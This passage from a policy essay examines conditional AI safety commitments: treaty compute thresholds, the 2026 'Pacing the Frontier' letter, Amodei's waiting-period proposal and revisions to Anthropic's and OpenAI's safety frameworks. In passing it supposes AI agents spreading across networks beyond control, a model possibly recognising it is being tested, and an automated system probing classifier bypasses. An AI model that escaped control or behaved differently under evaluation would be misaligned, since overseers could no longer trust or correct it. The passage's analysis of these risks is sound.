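which is just under the proposed limit. The concerned group's 20 per cent works out at about 0.26 per cent a year, or roughly 130 times the limit. The comparison is rough, because these forecasts cover all AI rather than one model, and people could lose control of a system without an existential catastrophe. Even so, a typical sceptic might approve almost every model under this rule, while a typical concerned expert might approve hardly any. Everything would depend on whose estimate the institute used.

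The 0.002 per cent limit is supposed to match the standard for nuclear reactors. In the full treaty paper of March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues instead mention an American goal of less than 0.01 per cent a year for damage to a reactor's core, which is five times as high. They leave the limit for AI undecided. Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to fail from the record of pumps, valves and past accidents, but no comparable record exists for superhuman AI.

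The paper also adds a computing-power threshold as a first filter, which the institutes would set and revise. Developers of models above it would have to give testers access to the models' inner workings during training and undergo audits of their security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much they use. The ongoing burden would therefore be much greater than under a simple promise to stop, though the heaviest duties would fall on the largest developers.

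The paper is less clear about what should happen when tests are inconclusive. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it also says countries should pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which seems to put the burden on the institutes. The difference could decide whether development pauses, since the UK's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

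It is also unclear who in China would make the decision. The TIME article lists China among the countries with an AI safety institute, but Scholefield and colleagues found that it had no official national one, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The American and Chinese governments would each have to accept a finding that their own companies must stop, possibly based on tests that the other government could not fully inspect.

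Rival treaties by Miotti and Wasil, the writer Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI put numbers on the computing power at which controls would begin:

| Proposal | Operations used in training | What would happen above this level |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Controls on development, with only a multinational consortium allowed above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Development only in a joint international laboratory, and a ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
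| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Developers need a licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Development depends on the results of safety tests |

The highest of these thresholds is ten thousand times the lowest. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, which exceeded the two lowest thresholds years before anyone proposed them. A threshold that has already been passed offers little to someone who expects advanced AI to be far off, because its restrictions would start as soon as the treaty took effect.

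Other researchers think it is a mistake to wait for any trigger. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a treaty to halt development before anyone can build superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Like the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, this would require countries to monitor each other's data centres. That is the hardest part of verification, and making the halt conditional does not avoid it.

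The conditional treaty also leaves out many of the harms that concern the public most. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* lists mass unemployment and extreme inequality among the subjects for possible later work. The TIME article provides little evidence that the treaty appeals to sceptics. The supporters it describes as thinking along similar lines, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy and Miotti, were all already campaigning against uncontrolled AI development, and it mentions LeCun only as someone the treaty might satisfy.

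No government appears to have responded to the proposal directly. The closest official response came in January 2026, when the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reports that a minister dismissed the idea and said Britain would best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI. Although the minister was discussing a moratorium rather than this treaty, a government that sees leadership as its main protection may also be reluctant to promise a future halt. Another British minister has accepted that loss of control "warrants close attention", according to the House of Lords Library.

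In the same debate, recorded in Hansard (2026), Lord Hunt urged the government to take up an offer from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. His condition depended on competitors' actions rather than on AI capabilities. A treaty that included the United States and China might satisfy it, but a capability threshold adopted by only one company or country would not.

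## The 2026 proposals to slow automated AI research

In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the American government to help make possible the kind of joint action Hassabis had in mind. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by early August.

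The letter is a few sentences long. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They argue that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted on Manton Reece's blog, 2026), and therefore ask the government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague.

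Mowshowitz describes the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In effect, they wanted governments to take on the ongoing burden of a conditional policy before anyone had specified what would trigger it.

### Who signed, and when they expect trouble

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories on the first day. It included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. The named signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Two nonprofits organised the letter, and Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a statement in which OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point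 in the future".

Seventy signatories left comments, and a few mentioned timelines. Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI in three to ten years. An anonymous Anthropic employee described a debate inside the companies about whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or four. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

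These comments are about different events, and only 6 per cent of signatories left one. Still, all the dates fall within ten years, so the people who gave them have short timelines. The letter is therefore poor evidence that conditional policies can unite people whose forecasts differ by decades.

The signatories disagreed more about whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous, but wanted the option to slow down in case that changed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

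Dawn Song, who had signed the 2024 call for an evidence-based policy blueprint and was now a vice president at Meta, wrote that "we may never need it". She also warned against arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture the true risk. Clyde and Song could sign the same letter because it set no threshold they could disagree about.

In a 4 September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a joint pacing framework immediately, without waiting for a further sign of danger.

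### The Institute for Progress and its thresholds

The most detailed response to the letter came from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to pace it is a good response.

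Fist and colleagues found the most evidence for the first claim, though it is mixed. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, AI models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for human researchers who had a similar amount of time, though there were only two of them. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. Fist and colleagues also point out that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress if data runs short or if skill at problems with checkable answers does not carry over to messier work.

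Their case for danger is more speculative. Faster progress could bring risks such as AI that helps design viruses much sooner, leaving less time to build defences. It could also reduce human oversight of the systems doing the research, or give one company models far more capable than anyone else's. Fist and colleagues consider these risks plausible if automation speeds up progress, but hard to assess on present evidence.

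*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says, "We aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides," partly because governments might regulate badly. A slowdown would also delay the new medicines and faster economic growth that more capable AI could produce. But the paper also raises the concern that a government with no plan would respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

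If pacing becomes necessary, they want it to take an if-then form. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. The Institute for Progress says that people who disagree about how far automation can go, and how much it would speed up progress, might be able to compromise on concrete thresholds.

If AI research exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. Progress might still be much faster than today. Fist and colleagues mainly want to avoid daily leaps like that of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better at hacking than its predecessors.

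The institute's proposal is a weaker commitment than Karnofsky's, which obliges a developer to delay. Crossing a threshold would only lead the government to *consider* moving resources. Fist and colleagues say they are not asking anyone to commit to a particular set of guidelines, and that the main benefit would come from planning for the "day after" an explosion in capabilities. They leave the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. A sceptic could easily accept this plan, but someone who expects automated research in 2027 would have no assurance that the government would act when it arrived.

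### Measures that pay off even if the forecast is wrong

The institute wants any measure taken now to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
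- It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third matters most for people with different timelines. In the earlier calculation, *p* was the chance that AI crosses the threshold, *H* − *C* was the harm averted minus the cost of the safeguards, and *c* was the standing cost. Suppose that preparation also brings a benefit *b* whether or not AI ever crosses the threshold. The rule is then worth having if

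*p*(*H* − *C*) + *b* > *c*.

With *H* − *C* = 80 and *c* = 6, the person who put *p* at 0.05 expected to lose 2 from a rule that needed years of preparation. If the preparation is also worth *b* = 3 for other reasons, that person expects to gain 1. If *b* is greater than 6, even someone who puts *p* at zero should accept the rule.

The institute's proposal to give CAISI at least $84 million a year comes close to meeting this standard. Over ten years, the $840 million would break even if it lowered the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.84 percentage points, without counting any other benefit. That is a large reduction to expect if automated AI research is the only danger and seems remote. But CAISI would also advise other agencies on AI's risks to computer networks, biological security and the financial system. Those risks matter at today's level of capability, so a person with a long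 timeline has good reason to support the proposal.

A "fully verifiable data center", another of the 23 recommendations, is much harder to justify to the same person. It would mainly help rival companies or countries check that the others were keeping an agreement, which they may never need if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. The technology might have other uses, such as tracking exported chips, but most of its value depends on *p*. The institute also recommends philanthropist-funded prizes for verification technology. These fit the criterion better because donors who worry about AI would pay for them, rather than taxpayers with longer timelines.

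Tighter controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment reduce manufacturers' sales whether or not AI automates research. People may support them to keep the United States ahead of China, or oppose them to keep trade open, regardless of how fast they expect AI to progress. The institute counts the controls as low-regret because they would provide time and bargaining power, but agreement on them depends more on attitudes to China than on forecasts about AI.

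Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had signed the letter, wrote in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the recommendations would give countries more options. Most of the recommendations would take effect immediately. Only the proposed guidelines contain thresholds, so the package's broad appeal comes mainly from its light burdens and side benefits, and much less from conditional rules.

### Amodei's speed limit

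Amodei argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. On 12 September he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

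He followed this on 30 November with an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow it enough for people to steer, and his law would have five elements. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account:

1. Companies would assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
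2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a release that was too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
4. A speed limit would prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds its own successor with no human involvement.
5. The law would pace the most capable models, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on new capabilities or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach and would let a regulator choose the thresholds.

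The last of these is a legally binding if-then commitment. It is also difficult to apply in practice, because a regulator that wants to block the *training* of a model above a capability threshold has to either predict the model's capabilities before it exists or test it repeatedly during training.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that significantly advanced the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Work on safety and security is exempt.

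A waiting period of fixed length restricts fast progress far more than slow progress. Suppose that each generation of AI takes *D* days to build, that developers need the latest model to build the next one, and that they make no progress during a wait of *w* days. The number of generations a year is then

365 / (*D* + *w*).

| Days to build each generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
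|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

At two generations a year, a 14-day wait makes hardly any difference. If automation cut the time for each generation to 14 days, the same wait would halve the number of generations a year, and a 90-day wait would reduce it by 87 per cent. The rule therefore has much of the benefit of a conditional policy, without anyone having to measure whether research has become "automated". Someone who doubts that research will ever be automated can expect the 14-day version to slow it very little.

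The longer version, a 90-day wait, would slow progress more, removing up to a third of it even at roughly today's pace. The real effect would be smaller, since developers could keep working with older models and save up their ideas to make a larger jump in each generation. Someone would still have to decide whether a model "significantly" advances the frontier, and whether a piece of research is about safety or capabilities.

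Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

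### Altman and Brockman's tiers

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published one of their own. They want flexible limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. Business Standard reports that a company would need safeguards before its systems crossed each threshold. Society could raise the limits as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI system that tried to follow instructions might become impossible to control if people could no longer understand its decisions.

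The first test would be whether people can monitor what a model is doing. To measure how capable it is, OpenAI proposes *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*].

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the right piece a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10.

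This measure has an advantage for a rule that must apply before a threshold is crossed, because perplexity falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate it differently. One reason is that they split text into different pieces. Suppose two models assign a passage the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −2,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,250, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.0, although they predicted it equally well.

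Perplexity may also fail to measure much of what makes newer models more capable. The Institute for Progress says a key driver of recent progress is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. This training can make a model better at research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Also, no perplexity value corresponds to a level of intelligence such as twice that of a person.

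Altman and Brockman do not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal is more conditional than Amodei's and further from something a regulator could enforce.

| Proposal | What starts at once | What depends on a condition |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Work on tools for slowing AI research | Any slowdown, on a condition the letter leaves open |
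| Institute for Progress | Most of the 23 recommendations | Possible transfer of staff and computing power once research exceeds a risk threshold |
| Amodei's proposed law | Risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators | A 60 to 90 day wait after each major advance, and a block on models past a capability threshold without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's own measures | The training delay and the hold on general releases | A 14-day wait after each model that advances the frontier |
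| Altman and Brockman | Regular publication of perplexity results | Safeguards before each higher tier |
| State lawmakers | A joint pacing framework | Nothing further |

Anthropic's two immediate measures have a condition for ending. The company will extend the training delay past January unless it is satisfied with its progress on safety.

### Capture, China and the White House

Anthropic's critics often accuse it of *regulatory capture*, which here means shaping the rules to keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a related complaint about Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not the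 officials who would control it, and that companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules.

Many replies defend the motives of the people involved. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the letter, believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere (*Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, 2026). Albergotti likewise judged that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their fears and that their dispute with the White House was about the nature of the technology (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). They may well be right, but sincere people can still write rules that favour large companies. The economist Alex Tabarrok has a better answer, arguing that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. Even so, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress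 leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it.

The delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. In October, before its shares went on sale, the company had also told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risks. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

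Some of the people who most fear AI think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the standard Anthropic wants other companies to match "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a race to adopt Anthropic's practices would not make AI safe.

The objection with the most political weight is competition with China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. If each generation takes 180 days to build, a 90-day wait per generation could set American companies back by up to four months a year, enough to lose a six-month lead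 in eighteen months unless China slowed down too.

Amodei proposes preserving the lead with export controls while seeking an agreement with China. The White House has already taken steps towards a hotline that the two countries would use to report AI incidents to each other. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, gives another reason why leading the race may not be enough. He warns that AI agents could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control, which would threaten the leading country as well.

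These arguments have not persuaded President Trump to slow down. In September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, "Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution"). Yet he and several technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Like Narayanan, Trump is much more willing to accept additional outside scrutiny than a slowdown.

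Other people doubt that self-improvement is near. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which presents the findings of a workshop that Khan helped organise, reports that only some observers see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming. Amodei agrees that today's AI cannot build its own successor, but thinks AI may be able to soon. METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, which supports some concern, though a company can move faster without removing people from the process. Doubt about self-improvement is a good reason to reject an immediate pause, but a weaker reason to reject a short waiting period.

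### Why support grew in 2026

In 2023, supporters of conditional pauses predicted that the idea would win over companies and researchers. The chief scientists of leading companies did not sign a joint request for pacing until 2026, so making a policy conditional was evidently not enough to persuade them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to that summer's leaps in AI capabilities.

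The signatories' comments support this explanation. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago". Stephanie Chan of Google said she kept being surprised, however often she updated her predictions. Incidents also influenced signatories. Walker Smith of Meta cited the attack on Hugging Face, which had become public less than two weeks before the letter.

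Shorter timelines cannot explain why the letter asked for the option to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. Hadfield, Sawyer and Song signed it, but their comments suggest that they would have refused to sign a call for an immediate one. Amodei rejects a pause even though he expects self-improvement soon. The conditional wording probably broadened the coalition, while faster progress gave people a reason to join it. Both the wording and the pace of progress had changed since the 2023 pause letter, so comparing the two letters cannot show how much each change contributed to the new letter's support.

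Amodei's commitments became less conditional as the danger seemed to get closer. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. In September it agreed to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and in November it delayed a training run while they continued.

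## What AI companies did when their thresholds came near

In 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised in it to stop training under stated conditions. Its models have since come close to several of the policy's thresholds, but in November 2026 nothing in the policy required Anthropic to delay a training run. Anthropic's record is therefore the longest available evidence of what a company does when the condition in an if-then commitment is close to being met.

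### The safeguards that started on time

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company's models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons would need ASL-3, with stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not know what such models would be like. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause.

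Anthropic also hoped to influence others. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls expecting rivals to adopt similar rules, which several did. It also expected that at each threshold its test results would persuade other companies and governments to act. It thought that by the time the necessary safeguards became too demanding for one company, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help.

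The first test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that Claude Opus 4 fell short of the weapons threshold. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. The main addition was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights.

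Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models this hard to misuse without a policy like this. Blocking dangerous requests reliably takes work from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He is less sure that the result was worth so much effort. The record on security is less clear, because staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought that even technical employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, a standard Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

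Even so, Anthropic started these safeguards early, has kept them since, and considers the burden reasonable. In the earlier calculation, a cautious trigger deterred the person with the low forecast, who expected to bear the burden of false alarms. Anthropic bore the burden of these safeguards itself, so no sceptic had to agree to them.

### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months after the precaution, Anthropic still did not know whether the danger was real, a state it called the *zone of ambiguity*. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high.

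Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a *wet-lab* trial, in which people work with real biological materials. It did not name the trial, but it probably meant the one described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, helped fund that trial. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the paper, had argued for tests clear enough to persuade policymakers and the public.

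The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

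Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

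The trial was too small for such difficult work. Its planners had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. With success as rare as it turned out to be, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with a one-sided test, they would have needed roughly

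(1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

people in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

The results are still mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. In each group, fewer than 7 per cent of participants finished even these simplified tasks, whereas Karnofsky's threshold was roughly a 10 per cent chance of producing and releasing a real weapon. But the participants had about 156 hours, while his imagined attacker has six months. Anthropic had also released several stronger models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

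Anthropic's own smaller trials were just as hard to interpret. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's written plans scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a warning level of 2 in advance. Evaluators then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The differences may be due to chance, since the trials were small, or the newer model may have recognised that it was being tested.

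Someone who expects dangerous AI soon can point out that Anthropic has failed to rule out the danger. A sceptic can reply that eight weeks of laboratory work found no significant effect on the main outcome. Both are right, so reaching the threshold did not settle their disagreement. Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would give it a case for asking others to act, but reaching this one left it with a weak case.

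### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause even if other companies did not. It blamed the ambiguous tests and slow government action. Some governments had begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks, but the American government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth, and crossing a threshold had not changed that.

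Anthropic's remaining reason was that no company could put some of the safeguards in place alone. Meeting RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

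Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new policies for GovAI, a research organisation:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by states | Protection required at a higher level | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
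| Automated AI research | A case that the risks are acceptable, once AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Work towards published safety goals, once AI can double the pace of progress |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

The old promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

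Anthropic's published safety goals form a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is not binding. Anthropic grades its own progress in public, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its weapons classifiers. Anthropic judged the system at least as good as all the outside testers it pays to do the same work. This supports the idea that a company will work towards a goal without threatening to stop if it fails, although Anthropic set this goal knowing that it would probably succeed.

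The policy has also become easier to change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions issued between September 2023 and February 2026, and Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but outsiders cannot plan around that freedom as they could around a promise to pause.

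### Karnofsky's reassessment

Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and had argued for it since February 2025. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says this put him under enormous pressure, which he had not planned for in 2023, to find that models fell short or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

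This problem affects any conditional rule in which the company judges its own tests. The earlier calculation treated *q*, the chance of detecting a crossing, as independent of the cost of the safeguards. If Karnofsky is right, *q* falls as that cost rises. Stricter safeguards could then protect people less than milder ones, unless someone outside the company decides when the threshold has been reached.

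Karnofsky also thinks the higher safety levels were poor targets. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or deploying models only in very limited settings. Staff had to choose between projects unlikely to succeed and ordinary improvements to security. He now believes a company works hardest towards targets that are ambitious but achievable.

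In 2023 he imagined a single threshold at which a company would recognise the danger in time to prevent it and have enough evidence to convince everyone else. He now expects a long gap between the point where a company can no longer show that its models are safe and the point where it can show that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone during that gap would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some rivals would treat its pause as an opportunity.

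Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic give him reasons to defend the change. Those ties also make his account of the pressure to deny that a threshold had been crossed more credible, because it reflects badly on the arrangement he helped to design. His claim that a pause by one company would achieve nothing is harder to assess, since no leading company had tried one.

### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on Anthropic's commitments, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies to trust one another and for governments to trust them. He gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep the commitments. In a companion post of the same title, he describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which leaves outsiders to trust Anthropic's judgement.

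Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned readers, in the clause about rivals, that it might. He accepts that the company gave many people the impression that its commitments were binding. But he argues that AI changes quickly, and that a rigid commitment can force a company to act in ways that are bad for safety. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is dishonourable. He also says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies.

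This defends the new policy better than it defends the old promise. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the earlier policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers would take that at face value. Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred candour to a promise it would not keep. They worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the new reports.

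People with short timelines who accepted a conditional policy as a compromise because they believed Anthropic would stop now have less reason to accept the next one.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

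In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use websites and software on a person's behalf, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had crossed the threshold. It took the same precaution with GPT-5. According to "GPT-5.3-Codex System Card", it did so again in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first release treated as High for cyberattacks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI treated its models as having reached this level when it was unsure whether they had. When it classified GPT-5.5 as High in April, it added safeguards, started a Trusted Access programme and published the test results, according to Anterola and colleagues.

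On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability, and it paused internal work on the model wherever stronger controls were not in place, Reuters reported in "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra" (August 2026). On 1 September, in "Path to Astra", OpenAI identified Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected organisations.

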